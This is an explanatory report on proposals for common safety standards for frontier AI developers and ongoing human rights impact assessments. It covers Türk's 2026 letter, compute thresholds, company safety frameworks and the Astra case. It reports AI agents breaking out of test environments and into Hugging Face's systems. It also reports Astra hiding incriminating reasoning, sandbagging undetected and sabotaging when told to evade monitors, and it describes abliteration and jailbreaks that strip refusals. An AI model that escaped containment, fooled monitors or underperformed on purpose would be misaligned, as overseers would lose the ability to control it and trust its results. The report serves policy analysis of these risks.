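# Common international safety standards for frontier AI developers and ongoing human rights impact assessments

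## The two proposals and the terms they use

Common international safety standards for frontier AI developers would hold the companies that build the most capable AI systems to one set of written, checkable requirements, whichever country they work in. The requirements would specify how a developer must assess, limit and report the dangers of its models. A human rights impact assessment examines whose rights a system affects, how severely, and what its makers or users must do about it. An ongoing assessment continues after the system's release because the system and its uses change.

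The two proposals have separate origins. Calls for common safety standards come mostly from people who worry about what very capable systems could do if misused or if they escaped human control. Impact assessments come from the field of business and human rights, which developed in response to mines, oil fields and clothing factories. On 14 September 2026, Volker Türk, the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights, combined the two in an open letter to governments and AI developers.

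In a July 2026 speech, *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, UN Secretary-General António Guterres also asked for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods of verifying their risks. By late September, a group of heads of state had issued "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". Brakel (2026) replied to it in *We must pressure AI companies* on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation. No worldwide standard of this kind is in force yet.

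### Frontier models and frontier developers

NDTV Profit's *'Unprecedented Risks'* describes frontier AI as the most advanced and capable models, able to do increasingly complex work in reasoning, coding, research and autonomous decision-making, which is roughly how the press uses the term. It is more useful to define a frontier model slightly more tightly, as a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. "General-purpose" excludes systems that only predict the shapes of proteins, however well they do it. Because the definition depends on the time, a model that led the field in 2023 no longer qualifies, although it can do as much harm now as it could then.

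Lawmakers find it hard to write a moving threshold into a statute, so they tend to set a fixed number. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 covers models whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer can calculate this figure before testing the model. The figure is a crude guide to ability, since training methods improve and a later model can match an earlier one with far less computation.

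A frontier developer is a company or other body that trains frontier models. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system, such as a hospital with a triage assistant or a welfare office that sorts claims by machine. One firm can be both, as OpenAI is when it trains a model and then runs ChatGPT on it. The distinction matters because the developer usually knows most about what the model can do, while the deployer usually knows most about the people it affects.

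### One requirement in five forms

People in this debate use the word "standard" for anything from slogans to laws. The differences show most clearly in a single requirement, such as the duty to report a serious incident. A serious incident is an event in which an AI system causes, or nearly causes, harm grave enough to warrant a report. The wordings below are invented examples.

| Form | The requirement, so phrased | Whom it binds | If someone breaks it |
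|---|---|---|---|
| Principle | Developers should be open about serious incidents. | Nobody in particular | Criticism, at most |
| Company policy | Our safety team will inform the board of every serious incident and will publish a summary where appropriate. | The company, until it rewrites the policy | The company decides |
| Voluntary commitment | We, the signatory companies, will share reports of serious incidents with one another and with our governments. | The signatories, as a matter of honour | Bad press; other signatories may stop complying too |
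| Technical standard | Within 24 hours of detecting a serious incident, the developer shall record the model version, the event log, the harm and the people affected, on the form in Annex B. | Any company that claims to meet the standard | Loss of a certificate, or of a contract that depends on it |
| Law | A developer shall report a serious incident to the Authority within 72 hours. Failure to report carries a fine of up to 2 per cent of annual turnover. | Every developer within the country's jurisdiction | The fine, which a court can enforce |

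A technical standard is the most exact of these but has no legal force of its own. Laws are often vague about method, so legislators tend to combine the two, putting the duty in a statute and leaving the technical details to a committee of engineers. A "voluntary framework" is any set of safety promises that a developer makes, alone or with others, without a legal duty to keep them. The term covers both company policies and voluntary commitments.

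Supporters of common safety standards want, at a minimum, requirements as exact as those in a technical standard. Some also want these requirements to be legally binding, while others do not, and supporters do not always make their position clear.

### What states owe and what companies owe

Human rights treaties bind states. The two central ones, both from 1966, are the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which covers rights including life, privacy and free expression, and the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which covers work, health, food and education. Lawyers usually divide a state's duties into respecting, protecting and fulfilling rights. A government respects privacy when its police do not use face recognition on a peaceful protest, and it protects privacy when it stops a company from doing the same. It fulfils the right to health when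 it builds a health service that people can use.

The duty to protect is the one that reaches AI developers, but only indirectly, because the treaty obliges the government, which must then oblige the company. Most frontier developers are based in the United States and China, which have ratified different covenants. The United States has ratified the covenant on civil and political rights but not the one on economic, social and cultural rights, while China has done the reverse. A standard based only on treaty duties would therefore have a different legal basis in each country.

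The Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, address companies directly. John Ruggie, a political scientist who worked on business and human rights for the UN Secretary-General, drew up the 31 principles and grouped them under three pillars. The first is the state's duty to protect people from abuse by businesses, which largely restates existing law. The second is the company's responsibility to respect human rights, which means avoiding harm to people's rights and dealing with the harm in which it is involved. The third is access to remedy. A remedy puts the harm right, for example by correcting a decision, paying compensation or ending the practice, and it can come from a court or from a company's own complaints procedure.

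Ruggie deliberately chose the word "responsibility" because the Guiding Principles create no new obligations in international law. Under the principles, companies should still respect human rights even where their own governments fail to protect them. National courts have begun to fill some of this legal gap. Türk observed that courts in Brazil, the United Kingdom, the United States, Thailand and Colombia had recently found that companies can be accountable for abuses linked to their operations, supply chains or environmental practices (UN News, 2025). Frontier models are a different sort of case because the harm often arises several steps away from the developer, through a deployer it may never have dealt with.

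A company shows that it respects rights through human rights due diligence, the continuing process of finding, preventing, tracking and accounting for harm. The Guiding Principles describe it as a cycle:

1. The company assesses the actual and potential effects of its activities on people's rights.
2. It acts on the findings.
3. It tracks whether its response has worked.
4. It communicates what it has done, including to the people affected.

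An ongoing human rights impact assessment is a repeated process. Suppose a developer plans to license a model to governments for summarising asylum interviews. In the assessment, it finds that the model garbles testimony in Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and Ethiopia. It refuses to license the model for that language until the error rate falls. Six months later, it compares the summaries with the recordings and publishes the result in a form that refugees' lawyers can use. If a government then adds a new language or purpose, the developer has to repeat the assessment.

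The impact assessment is only the first step of this cycle. Treating it as the whole cycle is a practical problem because a company can publish a thorough assessment without changing its product.

The risks are to rights-holders, the people whose rights a system may affect even if, like the asylum seeker in the example, they never use it. Where a company cannot deal with every harm at once, the Guiding Principles require it to start with the most severe, judged by scale (how grave the harm is), scope (how many people it affects) and how far the harm can be put right. The company's responsibilities also depend on its part in the harm. If it causes or contributes to the harm, it should stop and help to provide a remedy. If its product is merely linked to harm that a customer does, it should use its influence over the customer.

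How to apply all this to AI is still partly unsettled. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights, a group of experts appointed by the Council to promote the Guiding Principles, reported to the Council's 59th session that states are moving from voluntary guidelines to binding law on AI. According to ReliefWeb, the group also found that the rules are fragmented, lack universal standards and agreed definitions, contain broad exceptions, and involve civil society little. The UN human rights office has been trying to fill the gap. A study it published in June 2026 made due diligence the central concept for states' duties over the whole life of an AI system, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2026). The practice is still young. The office's technology project, B-Tech, and BSR, a consultancy on responsible business,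 launched joint work on building due diligence into the design of AI products only in July 2026, according to Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026).

### Two starting questions

A safety standard begins with tests of what a model can do, such as whether it can find and exploit software flaws without help. If its ability passes a stated level, called a capability threshold, the developer must add safeguards or stop. Assessors conducting an impact assessment begin with the people whose rights the system affects, and look at who will use it, on whom, and in what circumstances.

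Tests for dangerous capabilities and human rights impact assessments can reach completely different conclusions about the same system. A welfare office might use a cheap, three-year-old model to flag suspected fraud. Capability tests would find nothing notable, but a wrong flag can leave a family without money for food. A developer might also have an unreleased model that can break into well-defended computer networks. Evaluators can already measure that ability, but an impact assessor has no deployer or users to examine and could record little beyond a potential threat to almost everyone's life and privacy.

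In 2023 the disagreement was public. That May, more than 350 AI professionals, including the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Amnesty International's *Companies must act now to ensure responsible development of artificial intelligence* (2023) called it a "brutal double irony" that the people giving the warning were building the technology and already had the power to make sure it did no harm. Amnesty pointed to human rights due diligence as an existing tool for doing this.

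In principle, the dispute need not have been so sharp. Extinction would violate the right to life on the largest possible scale and could not be remedied, so a catastrophic risk ranks as high as possible on the Guiding Principles' measure of severity. Due diligence covers potential as well as actual harm. The main difficulty is that the two kinds of assessment require different evidence and methods. Knowing how to interview benefit claimants does not prepare someone to test a model for skill in cyberattacks, or vice versa.

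By 2026 the two proposals' demands had begun to overlap. In its *Submission to the United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), the Institute for Human Rights and Business (IHRB), a research organisation, asked for third-party verification and mandatory disclosure of incidents, both of which are common in AI safety proposals.

### Türk's letter of 14 September 2026

Türk's letter followed related appeals he had made throughout the year. In February, he warned at the AI Impact Summit in India that without guardrails AI risked deepening inequality and amplifying bias (Sharma, 2026, *AI must be based on inclusivity, accountability and global standards*). In a speech to national human rights institutions, he urged them to campaign for mandatory due diligence in the design, development and deployment of AI systems (summarised in Digital Watch, *UN commissioner calls for human rights-centred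 digital governance at GANHRI conference*).

On 7 September, he spoke much more gravely to the Human Rights Council. *Advanced AI could pose an "existential" threat, warns rights chief* (Raja, 2026) quotes him as saying that advanced AI, if left unchecked, could pose "an existential risk to humanity". The Free Press Journal's *AI could pose existential risk to humanity, UN rights chief warns* reports his minimum demand that the countries that host AI, and those in its supply chains, "come together around agreed red lines". He also asked for independent verification and closer work on security within the industry, and promised to write to the companies within days.

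The letter followed a week later, after a summer in which OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that some of their models had broken out of testing environments. The Tribune's *At a watershed moment for AI* gives the fullest account of the letter. Türk asked the companies to strengthen their existing controls, including automated monitoring of model behavior, and to share what they learn from safety incidents. He asked them to immediately limit their use of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, until research has made it safe. He also asked for human rights due diligence that incorporates agreed safety standards, which the whole sector would apply and keep improving under independent monitoring.

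In that last request, Türk combined the two proposals by making the safety standards part of the due diligence. On a natural reading, a developer would test for dangerous capabilities as part of its assessment, apply safeguards as part of acting on the findings, and monitor the released model as part of tracking. Elsewhere in the letter he wrote that "AI safety must mean more than the reliability of the technical product in question". That view fits this arrangement, though the press accounts do not present it as his reason.

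He wanted states that host frontier developers to make due diligence mandatory and ongoing. They should also arrange independent and technically competent verification of what AI agents can do, with access to models, documentation and testing environments. (An agent is a system that carries out tasks with little or no supervision.) Companies should have to report serious incidents in the testing and deployment of agents, and an independent body should have the power to investigate immediately, with full access. No AI system should have legal personality, so that identifiable humans always remain responsible for what an agent does. OhMyGeek!'s *Los derechos humanos están en peligro por culpa de la inteligencia artificial* (2026) adds a standing role for civil society in evaluating the effects of agents.

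Türk wrote that the few host states have "a particular obligation" to make their companies act responsibly, according to Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid 'existential risks'* (2026). This goes further than the Guiding Principles, whose official commentary holds that human rights law generally neither requires states to regulate what their companies do abroad nor forbids it. Since a model trained in California or Hangzhou reaches users nearly everywhere, most of the rights-holders Türk had in mind live outside the states he was addressing. He wanted those states to align their rules so that competition between them would not become "a race to the bottom", and he named the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which meets again in May 2027, as a place to do so.

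He welcomed the offer by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to coordinate the pace of development with competitors, but thought it "nowhere near sufficient" without law. The reports differ on what he called insufficient. Global Issues, which carried the UN news service's report, uses the term "self-regulation", while The Tribune uses industry "co-regulation", which more often means rules that companies and the state write together.

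### What the letter leaves undefined

Türk's open letter is an appeal, so it needn't be as precise as a statute. But anyone turning it into a safety standard would have to settle several things that Türk, as reported, did not.

Türk did not say at what level of capability a developer must add safeguards or stop, or where his "red lines" of 7 September lie. "Serious incident" is undefined, so a company could not tell whether it must report an agent that breaks out of a test environment but harms nobody. To "limit" recursive self-improvement could mean banning fully automated research or setting a modest cap on how much code a model may write for its successor.

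The proposals do not specify who would carry out the assessments. Verification must be independent and competent, but a national regulator, a new UN agency and a private auditor paid by the developer could all claim to qualify. The reports also differ on how safety standards would be monitored within companies. The Tribune refers to "internal independent monitoring", while OhMyGeek! refers only to independent supervision. The difference matters because a developer could hide problems more easily from an internal audit team than from an outside inspectorate. Under the Guiding Principles, companies carry out their own due diligence, with expert help and in consultation with the people affected, and making the process mandatory would not by itself transfer that task to anyone else.

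"Ongoing" could mean every year, every release or every change to the model. The commentary to the Guiding Principles calls for a fresh assessment on occasions such as the launch of a product or a major change in operations, and for periodic reassessment, but it doesn't specify how often. An annual review may be enough for a mine, but a developer that alters its model every few weeks could pass one based on a version it has replaced by the time the report appears.

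On sanctions, Türk asked only that states hold companies accountable, which leaves open whether a breach should lead to a fine, civil liability to the people harmed, or an order to withdraw the model. His letter also demands identifiable human responsibility, which rules out blaming the machine, but it does not specify which person should be responsible. An agent's action may trace back to the engineer who trained it, the executive who approved its release, the deployer who connected it to a payment system, and the user who typed the instruction.

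## Risk thresholds and the safeguards they trigger

Türk's letter did not specify how capable a model must be before its developer has to add safeguards or stop. Several AI companies and the European Union have already written rules on this, and most of them work the same way. They define which developers are covered, list the risks of concern and set a capability threshold for each risk. They also specify which safeguards each threshold triggers and how the developer can judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

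### Which developers the rules cover

Lawmakers usually decide coverage by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train a model. A common estimate is:

C = 6ND

Here C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model, also called weights) and D is the number of tokens (words and pieces of words) in the training text. For each token, the model makes a prediction, which takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N operations. The training program then works backwards from the error to calculate how to adjust each parameter, which takes about twice as many operations, or 4N. Many large models use only some of their parameters for any one token, and for those models N is the number of parameters used per token.

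Training a model with 100 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^11 × (2 × 10^13), or about 1.2 × 10^25, operations. This is just above the EU's threshold of 10^25, beyond which the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" and its developer must notify the European Commission. It is about an eighth of California's threshold of 10^26, which a model of this size would reach with about 167 trillion training tokens.

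The estimate covers only the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now also spend heavily on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program rewards success. If the model in the example generated 5 trillion tokens of attempts and then trained on all of them, this would add about 8 operations per parameter per token (2 to generate and 6 to train), or 4 × 10^24 operations, a third of the original total. California's law counts such later training, but someone who knows only N and D would leave it out.

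Neither the EU nor California counts the computation a model uses after training, although an agent that works on a problem for a day may succeed where a quick answer fails. If better training methods halved the compute needed for a given level of ability every year, then in a little over three years a developer could use 10^25 operations to match a model trained today with 10^26. It could also train a small model on the outputs of a large one and get much of the ability for a fraction of the compute. Compute is still a reasonable way to decide who must run tests, since outsiders can estimate it from the chips and electricity used.

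OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's main safety policy, covers any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold, and sets no compute threshold. It therefore includes powerful agents that only OpenAI's staff use and small models whose abilities have jumped unexpectedly. This criterion tracks ability more closely than compute does, but only OpenAI can apply it, because nobody else has its forecasts and test results.

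OpenAI's essay *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026) proposed shared thresholds, based on perplexity and other tests, that would also limit how far AI could exceed human abilities. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that gives each correct next token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), from the Greek outlet InfoCom, draws on TechCrunch and reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify the figures OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code. For now, perplexity therefore has most of the weaknesses of compute and is harder to check.

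### Which risks the rules name

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks three kinds of ability: help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and the acceleration of AI research. To be tracked, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, and new compared with what people could do without frontier AI, and its harm must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

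The company uses a different list for regulators. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how it complies with California's law and with the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. The document covers four risks, which are also the four the Code names:

- cyber offence
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons
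- harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model

The harm threshold is much lower here, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage from a single incident. OpenAI therefore covers manipulation in one document, although it removed persuasion from the other in 2025 because it judged that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm.

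The Code also asks developers to look for other large-scale risks, including risks to fundamental rights, which brings it closer to a human rights impact assessment than the companies' own policies are. But the welfare office with a cheap, three-year-old model would probably fall outside all of these rules. The model is likely too small, and wrongful fraud accusations are neither a new kind of harm nor one that kills thousands of people.

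### How the thresholds differ

OpenAI sets two risk levels, High and Critical. A model at High significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, while a model at Critical creates a new route with no ready precedent. In biology, a model reaches High if, compared with the tools available in 2021, it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole process using laboratory equipment without human help.

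Anthropic's two weapons thresholds similarly separate known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) from novel ones (CB-2). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in February, drops the company's earlier pledge to pause and relies mainly on published "Risk Reports" in which Anthropic assesses the dangers of its models. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) identified flexibility as the policy's fundamental design principle. This flexibility means outsiders have to keep track of changes. By the time Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026) in August, it had already updated its thresholds for novel weapons and for AI research.

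The thresholds for AI research show how hard it is to compare companies. Anthropic's threshold is AI-assisted research that doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. One of OpenAI's tests for its Critical threshold is a generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. A laboratory that cut the time for a new generation from 20 weeks to 8 would be moving 2.5 times as fast, which is enough for Anthropic's threshold but only half the speed this OpenAI test requires.

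Companies can also disagree about when a threshold applies. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met its AI research threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had published its judgement that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, had not met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. Both statements can be true, since one is about the company's direction and the other about a single model. A common standard would have to specify which triggers a duty.

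Google DeepMind defines "critical capability levels" as those at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if the company took no further precautions. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, these levels cover CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research. The company runs early-warning tests that should raise an alert before a model reaches one of these levels.

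The EU Code calls for each developer to define its own measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that its model has not yet reached. Two companies can therefore both follow the Code and set different thresholds.

### One model under four sets of rules

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It began treating the model with extra caution before it had decided. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the designation, its first at that level, in *Path to Astra* (2026).

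A model reaches the Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers) of every severity in many well-protected, critical systems without human help. It also reaches the threshold if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. Experts working with OpenAI tested Astra against a hardened web browser and operating system. Astra found unknown flaws in the browser and combined them to run commands on the underlying computer. In the operating system, it went from an ordinary user account to full control.

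The table shows how the four systems would treat a model with this ability.

| System | Where the cyber ability falls | Duties it attaches |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Critical | Safeguards during development as well as before release; a halt to further development until OpenAI has specified what a Critical standard of safeguards is |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | No formal cyber threshold; the ability would count as evidence in a Risk Report | A published assessment of the risk, with outside review in some cases; no fixed set of cyber safeguards |
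| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (2025) | At or above the critical capability level for cyber uplift, meaning enough help with high-impact attacks to add severe harm | A safety case before external release; protection of the weights at a recommended level |
| EU Code of Practice | The developer's own tier; OpenAI would use Tier 3, the top one, which repeats its wording for Critical | Risk assessment, safety and security measures, a report on the model, and release only if the developer finds the risk acceptable |

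OpenAI's policy is the most demanding on paper because it is the only one of the four that ties a halt in development to this ability. In practice, after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July, the company paused some frontier training for two weeks. It then continued smaller work under stricter controls and held back a large training run until 28 August. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

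Outsiders cannot easily judge whether OpenAI kept to its own rule. The 2025 framework requires a halt until the company has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, and it records OpenAI's expectation that it would update the document before any model reached that level. According to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, the company was still rewriting it in August. *Path to Astra* describes the safeguards and some test results, and concludes that they "sufficiently minimize" the risk. But it does not give a pass mark, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI met a standard or wrote one to fit its safeguards.

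### Safeguards for use, for the weights and for internal work

The most visible safeguards apply to people who use a model. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests and added classifiers, smaller programs that look for signs of misuse. It applies a stricter rule about what the model may help with to accounts it considers risky. It limited Astra's most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers at first and planned to give more defenders access later.

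On OpenAI's own jailbreak tests, in which testers try to trick a model into breaking its rules, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve still got past the refusals, and a determined attacker can try many times, so the classifiers and account checks have to catch what remains.

OpenAI acknowledged that these limits would also stop some agencies and businesses from fixing their own security flaws, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). A standard that measured only how much misuse a safeguard prevents would leave out this harm to legitimate users.

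The second group of safeguards protects the model's weights. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without classifiers or account checks, and can train away its refusals, so the safeguards on use depend on keeping the weights secure. OpenAI encrypts the weights, requires more than one person to approve access, logs that access, screens staff and hires outsiders to try to break in. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that after the August assessment, OpenAI added isolated test environments and tighter limits on network access for Astra, and paused work that did not meet the new requirements.

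The security a model needs depends on who might attack it. The research organisation RAND has proposed five security levels, ranging from protection against amateurs to protection against the most capable states, and Google DeepMind's framework draws on this scale. The 2025 version recommended the second level for models with dangerous cyber abilities and higher levels for models that could speed up or automate AI research. The second level seems low for a model like Astra, which a hostile state would have good reason to steal.

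Companies can also change which attackers their safeguards must withstand. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic amended its policy to exclude sophisticated insiders from the threats covered by its ASL-3 security standard. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under that standard. Anthropic called the revision minor, and perhaps no company could then have stopped such insiders. But the timing shows why a shared standard should specify the attackers before a developer has to meet it.

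By late 2026, Anthropic was devoting far more resources to this. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company delayed training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, partly to protect its weights better, and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. It had found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, considered that number typical of what AI tools were finding across the industry. If he is right, other developers probably have a similar number of weaknesses.

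The third group covers a developer's own use of a model, before or without any release. The Hugging Face break-in happened during one of OpenAI's tests, so a standard that applied only from release would not have covered it. For Astra, OpenAI required an alignment test (a check on whether a model behaves as its developers intend) before staff could use the model. It also encrypted checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, and monitored everything its agents did, including their written reasoning.

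IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on a later OpenAI post, describes how OpenAI also cut its frontier training environments off from the live internet and put several layers of isolation around them. But once staff start using a model, they may connect it to the internet, Slack, code and internal systems. Isolation is then less effective, so OpenAI has to rely more on the model's alignment and on monitoring.

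*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the extra computing cost of monitoring at about 20 per cent, which gives a company under competitive pressure a reason to do less of it. Monitoring may also become less effective. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra controlled its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too. Although OpenAI found that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall, these results suggest that a safeguard good enough for one model may not be good enough for the next, so a standard would have to require new evidence for each model.

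### Judging the remaining risk

No safeguard is perfect, so someone has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. At OpenAI, an internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group looks at a model's abilities, the ways it could cause harm, the strength of the safeguards, and the risk that other companies' models already pose. It then advises the company's leadership, which decides whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A board committee oversees the decision.

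The EU Code has a more structured acceptance test, in which the developer compares the model with its own tiers, allows a safety margin for uncertainty, and may go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable. Under its framework for regulators, OpenAI also records why it considers a risk acceptable and what could make that reasoning fail, which gives the company a reason to reassess the risk when circumstances change. But the developer still writes the criteria and applies them to its own models.

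One way to make the judgement more rigorous is to use a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers have long used safety cases for nuclear plants, railways and offshore oil platforms. A safety case breaks its main claim down into smaller ones that people can check.

Suppose a developer wants to release a model that could help a novice make a known biological weapon. The developer's main claim might be that the release does not significantly raise the chance of an attack. It could support this by arguing that the model reliably refuses such requests, that monitors catch users who get past the refusals before they can do much harm, and that only trustworthy scientists get wider access. OpenAI's framework suggests claims of these three types. Months of failed jailbreak attempts might be evidence for the claim about refusals.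 A reviewer would look for the weakest claim, and for attacks that would undermine several claims at once, such as theft of the model's weights.

Anthropic's August Risk Report uses this kind of argument for misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The report rates a hidden, severe and pervasive problem of this sort as "very unlikely". Anthropic judges it "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent catastrophic harm if such a problem existed. The combined risk depends on what these words mean, and readers could reasonably attach either of two invented pairs of percentages to them. If "very unlikely" means 2 per cent and "somewhat likely" means 60 per cent, there is a 0.8 per cent chance that Anthropic has such a model and that its safeguards would fail. With 5 and 50 per cent, the chance is 2.5 per cent, about three times as high.

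Aviation regulators require designers of large aircraft to show that a catastrophic system failure is "extremely improbable", which conventionally means a probability of less than one in a billion per flight hour. AI developers don't have the decades of accident data behind such figures, and a made-up probability could be worse than simply saying "unlikely". But a standard could at least require developers to define words like "unlikely" and apply them in the same way.

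Safety cases can also become a formality. In 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The official review found that its safety case had missed the danger, largely because the people who prepared it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. An AI company with a launch date has a similar incentive to assume that its model is safe. A safety case is therefore much more useful if a competent outsider can challenge it and delay the release.

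### Open-weight models

Most of these safeguards depend on the developer keeping control of the model. If a company publishes the weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy, and the developer can't then close a user's account, watch for misuse or take the model back. Users can also remove refusals by training the model on a modest number of examples. In another method, called abliteration, they find the pattern of internal activity associated with refusing and edit the weights to suppress it.

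Before publishing a model's weights, a developer can remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. This works better for specialised knowledge of viruses than for hacking, which is close to ordinary programming. The developer can also test the model as an attacker would. OpenAI's framework treats the release of weights as a reason for a new assessment and calls for testers to fine-tune the model to see what misuse they can get out of it. OpenAI did this with its gpt-oss models in 2025 and published them after concluding that the fine-tuned versions did not reach the framework's High threshold.

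For open-weight models, the threshold mostly determines whether the developer publishes the weights. If a model would be too dangerous without its refusals, a strict standard would keep its weights private. This would hurt researchers, who need open weights to study how models work, and small companies and poorer countries, which use them to avoid depending on a few American suppliers.

Governments and companies have so far avoided the choice. On 9 November 2026, nine heads of state or government and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and the French open-weight developer Mistral AI, signed a declaration in Paris. In the text published by the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, developers "acknowledge" the risk of removing safeguards and the importance of addressing it while preserving the benefits of open weights. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) mentions abliteration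 by name, but developers don't promise any particular measure. They commit to mechanisms for shutting models down, but only for operations "within their control", which excludes copies on other people's computers.

Neither Meta nor any Chinese developer signed, although both have been major sources of open-weight models. Amodei estimates that Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind American ones. If that is right, and if Chinese companies keep publishing their weights, strict safeguards on a model like Astra might give defenders less than a year to fix their systems before a similar ability becomes freely available. That time is valuable, but the rules for closed models could not extend it.

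### Common thresholds and immature science

The best argument for common thresholds is a clause in OpenAI's framework that allows it to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a model at the High or Critical threshold without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm the release, judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. These conditions are sensible, but if several companies had a similar clause, one careless release could allow all of them to lower their safeguards.

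A shared threshold would make that less likely. OpenAI argued in its November essay that common standards would let companies keep developing more capable models without disadvantaging the more cautious ones. It also complained that it had paused training, to its own detriment, without knowing whether its competitors applied comparable standards. OpenAI has an obvious interest in binding its competitors, but the problem it describes is real.

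Common thresholds would also help governments, which can't easily tell whether a model one company rates Critical is more dangerous than a model at another company's top level. This matters more as laws come to rely on company policies. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a study of twelve companies' frameworks, notes that new legislation increasingly uses them to hold companies to account and builds them into reporting requirements. If each company defines its own thresholds, the law may enforce a different standard for each company.

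The main objection to common risk thresholds is that the science is too young. Companies have repeatedly changed their minds about what to measure. OpenAI describes most of its loss-of-control tiers as "exploratory" and has no settled tiers for manipulation. A rule written in 2025 might have required companies to monitor a model's written reasoning, just before Astra showed how a model could evade such monitoring. Bad rules can also do harm, because a company may work on passing an outdated test instead of addressing a newer danger.

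This is a good reason to keep detailed safeguards out of a treaty or statute, but a weaker reason to have no common thresholds, because companies already have to set their own using the same immature science. The EU has partly addressed the problem by letting the Commission change the AI Act's compute threshold without a new law. The signatories in Paris likewise want common technical standards that keep pace with the models.

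The objection is also stronger for some risks than others. For biological weapons and cyberattacks, companies can describe fairly concretely what a dangerous model could do, and OpenAI already uses nearly the same definitions in its own policy and in the one it wrote for regulators. Governments could reasonably begin with common thresholds for these two risks. For manipulation and loss of control, it makes more sense to require developers to publish their methods and results for now, and set thresholds when there is better evidence about where they should be.

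## Testing models and checking developers' claims

A threshold is useful only if someone can tell whether a model has reached it. Developers and outside evaluators try to do this with dangerous-capability evaluations, in which a model attempts tasks that resemble the steps of a harmful act. These methods are new, and two competent teams can test the same model and get different results. A common standard would therefore have to cover how evaluators test, and also who does the testing, because developers currently run most of the tests or choose the people who do.

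### How an evaluation works

To test whether a model would allow a criminal with little technical skill to break into a hospital's computers, for example, evaluators first describe who the attacker is, what money and equipment he has, and which steps he couldn't manage alone. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models for the British government, reports that its counterparts in other countries agree on specifying a test's purpose before anyone builds or runs it. A team that starts from a convenient set of questions instead can easily end up measuring a capability no attacker needs.

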